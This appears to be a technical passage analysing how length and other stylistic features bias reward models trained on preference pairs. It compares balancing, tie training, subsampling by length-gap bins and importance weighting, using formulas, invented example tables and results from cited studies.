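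A reward model will therefore keep relying on length only if conditions depart from this ideal. Annotators may like length for its own sake, or the model may measure quality so poorly that length provides useful extra evidence of quality. The neural-network test was an example of the second case, since the core features had a noise scale of 1.0 and one of the shortcut features had a noise scale of only 0.15. Real reward models are probably in a similar position, because word count is much easier to measure than factual accuracy.

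Balancing a dataset can itself teach a model to penalise length. This happens if mean bias and leakage roughly offset each other in the original data, because removing only the mean bias leaves nothing to offset the leakage. This might explain part of the overcorrection that Bu and colleagues found on WebGPT, but they did not measure differences in quality, so the explanation is untested.

### Balanced data that penalise length

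For example, in half the pairs of a hypothetical dataset, the chosen response is better by 2 points and longer by 100 words, while in the other half it is better by only 0.5 points and shorter by 100 words. The longer response is chosen half the time, the mean difference in length between chosen and rejected responses is zero, and every label is correct.

Start with an ideal reward model, which has a quality weight of 1 and a length weight of 0. On the pairs with a large quality gap it gives the chosen response a lead of 2, so the slope of the loss is $1 - \sigma(2) = 0.119$. On the close pairs the lead is 0.5 and the slope is $1 - \sigma(0.5) = 0.378$. Counting length in units of 100 words, the gradient for the length weight is

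$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w_\ell} = -\tfrac12\big(0.119 \times (+1) + 0.378 \times (-1)\big) = +0.129$$

Gradient descent makes the length weight negative because the shorter response is preferred in every close pair, and the close pairs contribute about three times as much to the gradient as the easy ones.

The formula gives a rough idea of how far this goes. Here $\mu_q = 1.25$, $\mu_\ell = 0$, $S_{qq} = 2.125$, $S_{\ell\ell} = 1$ and $S_{q\ell} = 0.75$, which gives a quality weight of 1.6 and a length weight of −1.2. With those weights, a response that is half a point better but 100 words longer scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 relative to its rival, so the worse response wins. (The exact loss has no minimum on these data, because some weights rank every pair correctly and scaling them up always lowers the loss further. But the ratio between the two weights tends toward the same −0.75.)

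### Balancing within bands of quality

A dataset is marginally balanced for length when longer and shorter responses win equally often across the whole dataset. Conditional balance is stricter because it requires them to win equally often within each group of pairs that have a similar difference in quality.

The invented dataset above cannot reach conditional balance, because it has no pair with a large quality gap and a shorter winner. Discarding or weighting pairs cannot supply one. A milder version with 1,000 pairs can:

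| Chosen response better by | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins | Pairs kept after balancing the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 400 | 100 | 100 + 100 |
| 0.5 points | 100 | 400 | 100 + 100 |
| All pairs | 500 | 500 | 400 |

The original 1,000 pairs are already balanced by the marginal definition, but at the ideal weights they still give a gradient of 0.078, which pushes the length weight down. Balancing within each row makes the gradient zero, because pairs in the same row have the same slope and the contributions of long and short winners cancel.

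That argument also holds without the straight-line approximation. If the average difference in length is zero at every level of quality difference, the pulls cancel whatever the quality weight is. Because the loss is convex in the two weights, the best length weight is then exactly zero. The resulting model may still score longer answers higher on average, because they are often better, but it does not favor the longer of two equally good answers.

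Conditional balancing discards 600 of the 1,000 pairs in this example, even though the dataset looked fine beforehand. The developer also needs a measure of quality that does not depend on length, and this requirement is harder to meet. Programs that check mathematics and code only sort answers into right and wrong. If the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong in every pair, all the pairs fall into a single band, and conditional balance on that measure is the same as marginal balance.

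For chat, the measure of quality would probably be a rating from a language model or another reward model, and Hu and colleagues found that both tend to favour longer answers. Balancing on a biased rating passes its bias to the new reward model. Suppose the rating equals true quality plus 0.3 points for every 100 words. Balancing length within bands of this rating removes only the length preference that the rating doesn't contain, so the reward model still gives 100 extra words 0.3 times the weight it gives one point of true quality.

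The common kinds of balance compare as follows:

| What the developer balances | Mean bias | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs won by the longer response | Reduced, often not to zero | Remains |
| Full range of length differences | Removed | Remains |
| Length differences within bands of quality | Removed | Removed, if the bands are narrow and the quality measure is unbiased |

Equal win rates can leave a mean bias because they don't account for the size of the difference in each pair. If the longer response is preferred in half the pairs, where the gap is 200 words, and the shorter response is preferred in the other half, where the gap is 50, the chosen responses are 75 words longer on average than the rejected ones. The binned balancing that Bu and colleagues used avoids this.

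Marginal balance can still help when annotators strongly prefer length for its own sake. Mean bias is then far larger than leakage, so removing it should bring the length weight closer to zero, even if it overshoots. A developer cannot tell from the longer-wins rate alone whether this is the case, because the rate can also be high when annotators ignore length completely.

### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. It uses pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and labels one of them "chosen" at random. If the model scores one response 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 when that response is labeled "chosen" and 2.13 when the other one is, an average of 1.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is always 0.69, so training pushes the two scores together. Because the responses are equally good, the model can only do this by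 relying less on the features that differ.

Ties dilute both mean bias and leakage rather than removing them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, and let $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ be the average squared spurious difference in ordinary pairs and in ties. Under idealised conditions, the ties shrink the spurious weight to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

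of its former size. With 30% ties and differences of the same size, that is 70%. If the average squared difference in the ties is five times as large, it is 32%.

Moya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, but only 64% of the time when the researchers reversed the correlation. When 30% of the training data consisted of ties, pairs in which neither hotel was better, accuracy was 92% on similar data and 87% on the reversed data. Accuracy on the reversed data was only 77% when the researchers did not deliberately make the tied hotels differ in the spurious details.

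A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), showed that a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally, and that some ties can increase reliance on spurious features. The paper's selection rule that needs less computation first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then picks the ties whose two responses get the most unequal scores from that model. On a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties picked this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, where the researchers added emojis to safe and unsafe answers, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

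Tie training adds pairs to the dataset, so it is not strictly a correction to existing data. The selective version builds each tie by altering the spurious features of a chosen response, which is easy for emojis and hard for length, since shortening an answer usually removes some content. Comparisons that annotators marked as equal could serve as ties without any editing, but annotators who like length will call a pair equal when the shorter response is a little better, and a model trained on such ties would learn their preference. Both sets of experiments used artificial spurious features, so how well ties work on natural preference data is still unknown.

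### Balancing every feature

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing everything that predicts the label cannot work. Their main example, from text classification, is a sentiment dataset with four training sentences. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs as shortcuts, and if it learns that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

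Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn from this dataset, because the pairs carry all the information. "Very good", for example, would be positive as often as it is negative. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the general point that balancing every combination of features, up to the length of the longest document, removes all learnable signal. They leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and still keep enough signal.

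Another objection is to the goal of removing correlations. Some are useful defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model without them would do worse whenever the context is incomplete.

Suppose people prefer bullet points in 80% of comparisons when they ask for instructions, and in 20% when they ask for a letter of condolence. If the dataset has equal numbers of each prompt, bullet points are preferred in half of all comparisons, so the totals show no preference. Both preferences are legitimate, and balancing bullet points within each type of prompt would remove them. But the same balancing would be right if the preference within each type came from a quirk of the models that wrote the responses.

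The reply to Schwartz and Stanovsky is that a developer doesn't need to balance every feature, and can balance only a few that should not decide the label, such as length and Markdown, while leaving accuracy, relevance and tone alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky's paper partly supports this. They acknowledge that balancing reduces some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social biases, where the purpose is to remove a default. They also cite Jacob Eisenstein, who concluded that only domain knowledge can identify which correlations are spurious.

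This reply seems right about the loss of signal. Word counts and headers are weak evidence of whether an answer is correct, so balancing them leaves most of the useful signal in place. But the number of combinations still limits how many features a developer can balance at once. If each of six features can favour the chosen response, favour the rejected response, or be equal, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and five bands of quality raise the number to 3,645. A dataset of 50,000 pairs would have about 14 pairs per combination on average and none in many of them. Balancing only one or two features avoids this, but then the model may rely more on the others.

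The argument also applies to automatic filters. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that when dataset builders remove the examples that are easy for a model, using a more capable model removes more of them, and in the limit nothing is left to learn from. This risk is smaller for a filter that uses only style counts, because it cannot identify correct answers.

### A controlled test with 10% and 90% contamination

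The theory implies that reliance on a spurious feature should depend on how the feature is distributed across pairs. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied this distribution directly in a controlled study, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They built nine training sets for mathematics, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints, and planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples in each. They trained Llama models of three sizes (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) with three methods: DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the chosen responses, and KTO, which learns from responses individually labelled good or bad. They tested the resulting 162 models on ordinary versions of the tasks.

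Average accuracy over the three model sizes changed as follows between 10% and 90%:

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain a set word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: correct answers all lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
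| Documents: answers come late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: every chosen response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

DPO's accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points on any of the nine tasks. SFT's accuracy sometimes fell sharply and sometimes improved. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that heavy contamination often but not always lowers accuracy, and that no training method is best in every case.

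The DPO results are weak evidence that developers can leave an imbalance alone. The tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether the models had picked up the planted pattern. A correct solution can needlessly contain the word "number", just as a correct answer can be padded. The tests also did not reverse the correlation, which is when Moya and colleagues expect the most damage. And DPO made only one pass over the data at a low learning rate, so these models may not have changed much during training. Accuracy on document questions was close to 30% in almost every DPO run, which is consistent with that explanation.

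The 10% and 90% conditions also differ less than they appear to. Where the pattern was an added word or date, it appeared only in chosen responses. Let $p$ be the share of pairs that contain it, with the difference coded as 1 in those pairs and 0 elsewhere. The mean bias $\mu_s$ and the average squared difference $S_{ss}$ are then both $p$. If we ignore quality, the spurious weight in a reward model is $2\mu_s/S_{ss} = 2p/p = 2$, whether $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. A higher share makes the model learn the pattern faster, since the first training step is proportional to the mean bias, but it need not change the final weight.

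For a developer correcting a dataset, the win rate among pairs that differ in a feature matters more than the number of such pairs. If the developer discards most of the pairs in which only one response has a table, the model will learn a preference for tables more slowly, but it can still learn it if the response with the table wins in all the remaining pairs. The developer has to keep pairs in which the response with the table loses, or give more weight to the few that exist.

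## Subsampling pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often

Subsampling is the simplest way to correct a dataset because it doesn't require changing the loss or the training code. Most of the discarded pairs are ones where the longer response won, and discarding them also removes anything else the model could have learned from them.

### The procedure

The usual version, from Singhal and colleagues, subsamples pairs so that the length differences are symmetric. Pairs whose chosen response is about 20 tokens longer than the rejected one are as common as pairs whose chosen response is about 20 tokens shorter, and the same holds for every other length difference.

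1. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's length from the chosen response's length.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by the size of that difference, ignoring its sign. Singhal and colleagues used bins 10 tokens wide.
3. Within each bin, count how often the longer response won and how often the shorter one did.
4. Keep every pair on the smaller side, draw the same number at random from the larger side, and discard the rest.
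5. Add back any pairs whose responses are equally long, shuffle, and train.

With an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs and much wider bins, the counts might look like this:

| Length gap, in tokens | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 180 | 220 | 360 |
| 50–99 | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| 100–199 | 140 | 50 | 100 |
| 200–399 | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| 400 or more | 30 | 0 | 0 |
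| All pairs | 620 | 380 | 680 |

In the first row, the shorter response wins more often, so the procedure discards 40 of its wins. In the last row, the shorter response never wins, so the procedure discards all 30 pairs.

Work on image and text classifiers often uses a harsher rule. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) subsamples every group to the size of the smallest one. That rule would discard every pair in this table, because one of the ten groups is empty. For preference pairs, only the two sides of each bin have to match, and the bins can stay different sizes.

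### How much data survives

Let $n_b^+$ and $n_b^-$ be the numbers of pairs in bin $b$ that the longer and the shorter response won. The number of pairs kept is

$$2\sum_b \min(n_b^+,\, n_b^-)$$

With only one bin, if the longer response wins at a rate $p$ above one half, subsampling keeps a share $2(1-p)$ of the dataset. Splitting the bin can never raise the number of pairs kept, because the smaller sides of the bins cannot add up to more than the smaller side of the whole dataset. In the example, one bin would keep 760 pairs and five bins keep 680. The formula also covers pairs whose responses are equally long, as long as each counts as half a win for the longer response.

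For the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues balanced, the ceilings are:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 18,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Largest share that can survive | 88.6% | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| Largest number that can survive | 15,900 | 80,800 | 29,500 |

Their 10-token bins must have kept somewhat fewer pairs. These losses are modest because the imbalances are mild. Balancing would discard at least 74% of the Gemma pairs that Curci and colleagues generated, where the longer response won 87% of the time.

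### Bin width, empty bins and random draws

Wide bins leave some of the length imbalance in place. With a single bin, the example would keep 380 wins for each side, but the length gaps would be larger on average in the pairs that the longer response won. If each gap is taken as the midpoint of its range, or 500 tokens for the last range, the chosen responses would still be about 31 tokens longer on average. In general, the mean bias left after balancing is less than half the bin width, because each side supplies half the pairs in a bin and the two sides' average gaps differ by at most one bin width. With 10-token bins, the remaining bias is under 5 tokens.

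Narrow bins lose a larger share of their data to chance imbalances. Even if longer and shorter responses are equally likely to win, their win counts in a bin with $n$ pairs will differ by about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ on average, and the procedure discards that many pairs. This removes about 8% of a bin with 100 pairs, 16% of a bin with 25, and always the only pair in a bin with one.

A sensible compromise is to use narrow bins where pairs are plentiful and wide ones where they are scarce. The effect of a fixed bin width also depends on the dataset. Responses average 236 tokens in Stack and 45 in RLCD, so a 10-token bin is 4% of a typical response in Stack and 22% in RLCD. Binning by the ratio of the two response lengths in each pair would avoid this.

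Bins with an empty side are a bigger problem than their few pairs suggest. If every pair with a gap above 400 tokens is dropped, the reward model never learns to compare responses that differ that much, and it has to extrapolate if reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards such lengths. Merging the last two rows of the example helps a little. The merged bin has 120 wins for the longer response and 20 for the shorter, so subsampling keeps 40 pairs, about five of which would have a gap above 400.

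Each random draw from a dataset gives a different training set, so a developer should train on several draws before trusting a small difference in results. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran every configuration five times on four classification benchmarks, redrawing the subsample and reshuffling the data each time. When they balanced groups by subsampling, the standard deviation of their main measure was between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points. Both Singhal and colleagues and Bu and colleagues report a single figure for each balanced reward model, so a gap of a point or two between their results may be noise.

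The validation set needs balancing too. Idrissi and colleagues found that, with subsampling, choosing the model by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered accuracy on the worst group by 10.4 points. A developer who balances the training pairs but picks the checkpoint that scores best on unbalanced validation pairs is selecting for length bias again.

### Balancing several features at once

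Correcting for length alone may replace one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during reinforcement learning and got shorter answers, but the policy also became more confident and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They tested a penalty rather than a balanced dataset, but with either method the reward can come to depend instead on a feature that correlates with length.

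Developers can balance several features at once by balancing their combinations. Balancing one feature at a time does not work well, because discarding pairs to balance bullet points disturbs the balance of lengths, and repeating both passes discards more pairs each time. For classifiers, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) defines a group as one combination of a class and a spurious feature, so the number of groups is the number of classes times the number of spurious features. With preference pairs, each combination of differences has an opposite. For example, the opposite of "the chosen response is longer and has fewer bullets" is "the chosen response is shorter and has more bullets". The developer subsamples until each combination is as common as its opposite.

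Matching combinations with their mirror images roughly halves their number, to $(3^k-1)/2$ couples for $k$ features: 4 for two features, 13 for three and 364 for six. Even if 50,000 pairs were spread evenly over the 364 couples, subsampling would discard about 7% of the data because of chance imbalances alone, or 15% if each couple were also split into five quality bands. Real pairs are spread unevenly, so many couples would be far smaller and lose most of their pairs. Two or three features is probably the practical limit for a dataset of this size.

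### What balancing did to three datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each balanced dataset and, where they could, used each reward model to train a policy. Simulated annotators then compared these policies with policies from ordinary training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, before → after balancing | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
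| Length–reward correlation, before → after | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Output of the starting model, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Output of the ordinary policy | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Output of the balanced policy | no result | 148 | 82 |
| Balanced policy preferred to ordinary policy | no result | 57% | 44% |

Balancing had a different outcome on each of the three datasets. On Stack, it removed nearly all of the correlation with length, and the reward model still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly. The policy wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning, and the annotators preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack contains other features that are easy to learn once length stops being useful.

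Truncation may explain part of the Stack win. Outputs were capped at 256 tokens, and the ordinary policy's average length was right at that limit, so most of its answers must have been cut off. An annotator could prefer a finished answer to a truncated one regardless of what the reward model had learned.

On WebGPT, the correlation of −0.13 between reward and length is weak evidence that balancing worked, because the reward model is right only 52.6% of the time. That is close to guessing, and random scores would also have almost no correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues report no policy for this dataset. The most likely explanation seems to be that the reward failed to rise, which is what a dash means in their table of other interventions.

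Bu and colleagues applied the same procedure to the same dataset with newer starting models, and accuracy fell less each time than it had with LLaMA-7B. It fell by 3.2 points with Vicuna-7B, 3.6 with Llama 3 8B and 5.7 with Vicuna-13B. A stronger starting model may learn from other signals in the pairs that LLaMA-7B did not use, but strength cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger Vicuna lost more than the smaller one.

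RLCD is the awkward case. The data were balanced, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, and the reward model still preferred long responses almost as strongly as before. The balanced policy lost to the ordinary one, although it was probably still an improvement on the starting model, which won only 37% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy. Besides the small set of easy pairs that Singhal and colleagues blame, there are two other candidates:

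- The 10-token bins were coarse for 45-token responses, and could have left a small mean bias.
- In RLCD, a model told to be helpful presumably elaborates more, and a reward model that learns to recognise elaboration will score longer samples higher even if it ignores length itself.

If the second candidate is right, some of the 0.62 is not bias. This may make dialogue hard to correct. Bu and colleagues trained a reward model on balanced WebGPT pairs and then tested it on other datasets. Its correlation with length was still 0.32 on Anthropic's dialogue data (down from 0.66), but −0.05 on StackExchange answers.

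Subsampling could also discard the wrong pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that the chosen responses in an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset are shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet the scores of an ordinary reward model trained on it had a correlation of 0.533 with length. If the shorter response also wins more often in that dataset, balancing would remove pairs in which the shorter response wins, and those pairs teach the model not to reward length. It is therefore worth training one model on the original data and measuring its length bias before discarding any pairs.

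### How much of the accuracy drop comes from the test set

Part of each drop may come from a test set that itself favours long responses, as it did for Bu and colleagues on WebGPT. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on pairs that the longer response won and $b$ its accuracy on the others. On a test set with longer-wins rate $p$ it scores $pa + (1-p)b$, and on a balanced one it would score $(a+b)/2$. The difference is

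$$\left(p - \tfrac12\right)(a - b)$$

Singhal and colleagues do not split their accuracies this way, but Bu and colleagues do for WebGPT. Their ordinary reward model was 44.7 points more accurate when the longer response had won, and their balanced one was 7.1 points less accurate, a shift of about 52 points. Suppose the shift was the same in the earlier experiment, and that its test sets were as imbalanced as its training data:

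| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured drop in accuracy, in points | 8.9 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Part due to the test set | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Remaining drop | 5.9 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The WebGPT column is the most reliable because the borrowed figure comes from that dataset. To account for the whole 8.9-point drop there, the shift would have to be 156 points, which means going from almost always choosing the longer response to almost always choosing the shorter one. So most of the drop in that run was real. On Stack, more than half of the drop could be an artefact.

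The RLCD column is almost certainly wrong because it is calculated as if balancing changed how the model treats length as much on RLCD as it did on WebGPT. The correlation on RLCD barely moved, so most of the 6.9-point drop there is probably a real loss, with very little bias removed.

Other corrections show the same trade-off. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two existing methods that adjust scores for length often gained accuracy where the better response was shorter and lost it where the better response was longer. A developer who has both reward models can measure the trade-off directly, rather than estimate it, by subsampling the test set in the same way as the training set and scoring both models on it.

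### Stopping before the data are balanced

Since some of the preference for length is legitimate, a developer may want to reduce the imbalance without removing it. Subsampling a single bin to a target longer-wins rate $q$, between one half and $p$, keeps a share $(1-p)/(1-q)$ of its pairs. Lowering the longer-wins rate in RLCD from 63.1% to 56.5% would keep 85% of the pairs, compared with 74% for full balance.

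Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, set the target with a formula. They split the pairs into those in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, a share $f^+$, and the rest, a share $f^-$. The share of the first kind in the new training set is

$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2f^+ - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

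where $\tau$ is a temperature that the developer chooses. For mild imbalances this is close to $\tfrac12 + (f^+ - \tfrac12)/(2\tau)$. A temperature of 1 therefore halves the imbalance, a temperature of one half leaves it as it was, and anything lower makes it worse. Starting from 63.1%, a temperature of 1 gives 56.5%, 2 gives 53.3% and 0.25 gives 74%. The formula uses only two groups, so the sizes of the gaps can stay lopsided.

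Balancing doesn't shrink Zhang and colleagues' training set, because they train these reward models on only 30% of the pairs anyway. For an even split, the shorter response needs to have won only 15% of the pairs in the full dataset. In general, balancing leaves the size of the training set unchanged if that set is smaller than $2(1-p)$ of the data.

The researchers use their reward models to select training pairs for DPO. Each model learns a single aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and together they pick out pairs on which the aspects agree. When the researchers removed the length corrections, the selected pairs trained a worse policy. But they removed both the balanced sampling and a length penalty in the loss at the same time, so the experiment does not show what the sampling contributed.

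### Does the lost volume matter?

Losing a fifth of the pairs seems to do little harm in itself. Zhang and colleagues also ran DPO on random subsets as a baseline. On UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.1% against GPT-4 when trained on all the pairs and 19.6% when trained on a random 30%. Qwen2.5 7B reached 15.6% with all the pairs and 16.0% with the subset. On the smaller HelpSteer dataset, keeping a random half lowered Llama's win rate from 10.0% to 8.5% and left Qwen's unchanged. They had built conflicting labels into these datasets, which makes extra pairs less valuable than they would be in clean data.

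Singhal et al. found similar evidence when they trained reward models on roughly half of each dataset, keeping pairs on which an earlier model had been unsure. Balancing could have kept more pairs, yet accuracy was higher with this subset than with balanced data on WebGPT (58.8% against 52.6%) and RLCD (77.2% against 73.1%). It was lower on Stack (59.5% against 61.9%). So on WebGPT and RLCD, which pairs the balancing removed probably mattered more than how many.

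Classifiers can perform well after losing a much larger share of their training data. In one of the benchmarks that Idrissi and colleagues used, the task is to classify whether a person in a photograph is blond, and blond men are rare. Shrinking every group to the size of that one keeps only 5,548 of 162,770 photographs, yet accuracy on the worst group rose from 79.7% to 85.6%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. Discarding data to balance only the classes, ignoring the spurious feature, lowered that average from 73.5% to 69.6%.

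Some theory supports these results. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that in the worst case the size of the smaller group limits every method, so extra examples of the larger group cannot help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows that, for some simple classifiers, subsampling beats training on all the data when the data distribution has tails, as a normal distribution does, and makes no difference when it has none. In preference data, the smaller group is the pairs in which the shorter response won, and subsampling keeps nearly all of them.

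I expect discarding examples to do more harm with preference data than with photographs, however. Hair colour is easy to label, whereas preference labels are so noisy that ordinary models predict only 60% to 80% of them correctly. Averaging out that noise takes many examples. The discarded pairs also contain information about accuracy and relevance that applies just as well when the shorter response is better.

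### Which kinds of pairs disappear

Step 4 of the procedure discards at random within a bin, but the losses do not fall evenly on different kinds of prompt. With a single bin, each pair that the longer response won survives with probability $(1-p)/p$, which is 0.585 for RLCD's rate of 63.1%, and every other pair survives for certain. A type of prompt therefore shrinks in proportion to how often long answers win on it. The rates in the middle column are invented:

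| Type of prompt | Longer response wins | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a detailed explanation | 90% | 63% |
| Short factual questions | 50% | 79% |
| Harmful requests that call for a refusal | 20% | 92% |

The balanced dataset has relatively more refusals and fewer explanations than the original. Rare styles are at greater risk of disappearing. If a style appears in only three pairs and the longer response won all of them, the chance that none survives is 0.415³, or about 7%. If those pairs fall in a bin where the shorter response never won, all three are removed. Long essays, large tables and complete programs are most likely to be lost, because they tend to produce the biggest gaps in length.

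Sources shrink unevenly for the same reason. *RRM* (2024) plots lengths separately for each source in a mixed training set and finds that chosen responses are longer on average in SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Balancing a mixture as a whole can also leave each source unbalanced. Suppose two sources have 5,000 pairs each, and the longer response wins 70% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. The longer response wins 6,000 pairs overall and loses 4,000, so subsampling discards a third of the pairs it wins. The longer response then wins 61% of the remaining pairs in the first source and 40% in the second.

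Balancing each source separately also discards 2,000 pairs, but takes them all from the first source, so longer responses win 50% of the time in both. It discards more pairs only when the sources lean in opposite directions. The same approach works for prompt types and personas, though a persona like the "AI professor" in *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* might deserve an exemption, because its preference for long answers is arguably what the model should learn.

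To see what a correction has removed, the developer can compare the dataset before and after:

- For each source, prompt type, language and style, compute the share of pairs that survived. A random subset of the same size is the right yardstick. If 74% of all pairs survive, a type with 200 pairs should keep between about 68% and 80% by chance.
- Count the distinct prompts that remain. Losing one of five pairs on a prompt matters less than losing its only pair.
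- Represent each prompt as a vector with an embedding model, and measure how far each lost prompt is from its nearest surviving neighbour. A cluster of lost prompts with no close neighbour is a topic that has vanished.

If subsampling leaves too few pairs in a group, using wider bins for that group will restore some of the discarded pairs but make the balance less exact.

It is still unclear how much this loss of variety harms a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested random subsets, which can't show this because they shrink every kind of prompt equally. The closest evidence is the drop on StackExchange answers that Bu and colleagues saw after balancing WebGPT, but it could come from losing pairs with long technical explanations or just from losing a useful length shortcut. Training a third reward model on a random subset as large as the balanced one, with the original mix of prompts, would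 separate the effect of having fewer pairs from the effect of balancing. Training a fourth on a balanced subset that also keeps that mix would show how much of the effect of balancing comes from lost variety.

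## Weighting pairs by how predictable their label is from style

Weighting keeps the pairs that subsampling would discard and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. The weight is below 1 if style predicts the pair's label and above 1 if the label goes against style.

### Deriving the weight

Call the two responses A and B, in random order, and let $d$ be the list of differences in their surface features. If style carried no information about the label, A would win half the time at every value of $d$. In real data A wins with some other probability. The importance weight compares the two situations for the label that the annotator actually gave:

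$$w = \frac{0.5}{P(\text{observed label} \mid d)}$$

Among $n$ pairs with the same $d$, let $p$ be the share that A won. The $np$ pairs that A won have a total weight of $np \times 0.5/p = n/2$, and the $n(1-p)$ pairs that B won also have a total weight of $n/2$. This holds at every value of $d$, so the weighted data contain no association between these features and the label. A reward model given only $d$ would therefore do best by scoring all responses equally.

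Suppose the longer response won 700 of 1,000 pairs that all have about the same length gap:

| Winner | Pairs | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 700 | 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 | 500 |
| Shorter response | 300 | 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 | 500 |

The total weight is still 1,000, so this length gap counts for as much in the dataset as it did before. Subsampling would keep 600 of these pairs and nearly all the pairs in a balanced bin, so length gaps with lopsided labels would make up less of the dataset.

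*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) proved a more general version for text classifiers. It weights each example by $Q(y)/P(y \mid z)$, where $z$ is the features that should not matter and $Q(y)$ is the share of label $y$ in the ideal dataset. For preference pairs in random order, $Q(y)$ is 0.5. In one of the paper's datasets, annotators marked 57.4% of comments containing the word "gay" as toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. If that word were the only feature in $z$, a toxic comment containing it would get a weight of 0.17 and a harmless one would get 2.12.

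The experiment used many identity terms and the length of the comment. Weighting reduced the total difference in false positive rates between identity terms from 7.41 to 4.80, while AUROC on the original test set fell only from 0.960 to 0.956. Adding 4,620 new comments to balance the data, which costs more, reduced the total difference to 5.29.

Their proof assumes that the bias in the dataset depends only on the label and on $z$. For preference data, this means the pairs in which the shorter response won must resemble those in a balanced dataset. If most of these winning responses are refusals, the weights will make refusals count for more, and the model may learn much more about refusing than about brevity.

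### What the weights leave behind

The weights remove mean bias from every feature in $d$, but they don't remove leakage. Adding a quality score to $d$ would make things worse, because the weights would then also remove the association between quality and the label. For the same reason, the model that estimates the probabilities should take only style counts as input, not the response text.

In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) derive the same weight and describe another way a spurious feature can still affect the score after reweighting. Some inputs depend on both the label and the spurious feature. For example, the number of factual errors in a response depends on how careful the writer was and how much they wrote. A reward model can estimate care more accurately if it adjusts for length, so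 that a few errors count less against a long response. Length then affects the score even in data where length alone doesn't predict the label.

They also add a training penalty that discourages the model from keeping such information. They tested the weights and the penalty together on data that reversed the spurious correlation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 61% on chest X-rays and from 66% to 83% on photographs of birds. A model trained on balanced photographs got 90% on the birds. These results do not show how much the weights and the penalty each contributed.

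### Estimating the probability

With one feature, the developer can sort pairs into bins by length gap and count. The invented dataset of 1,000 pairs from the discussion of subsampling gives these weights:

| Length gap, in tokens | Longer won | Shorter won | Weight if longer won | Weight if shorter won |
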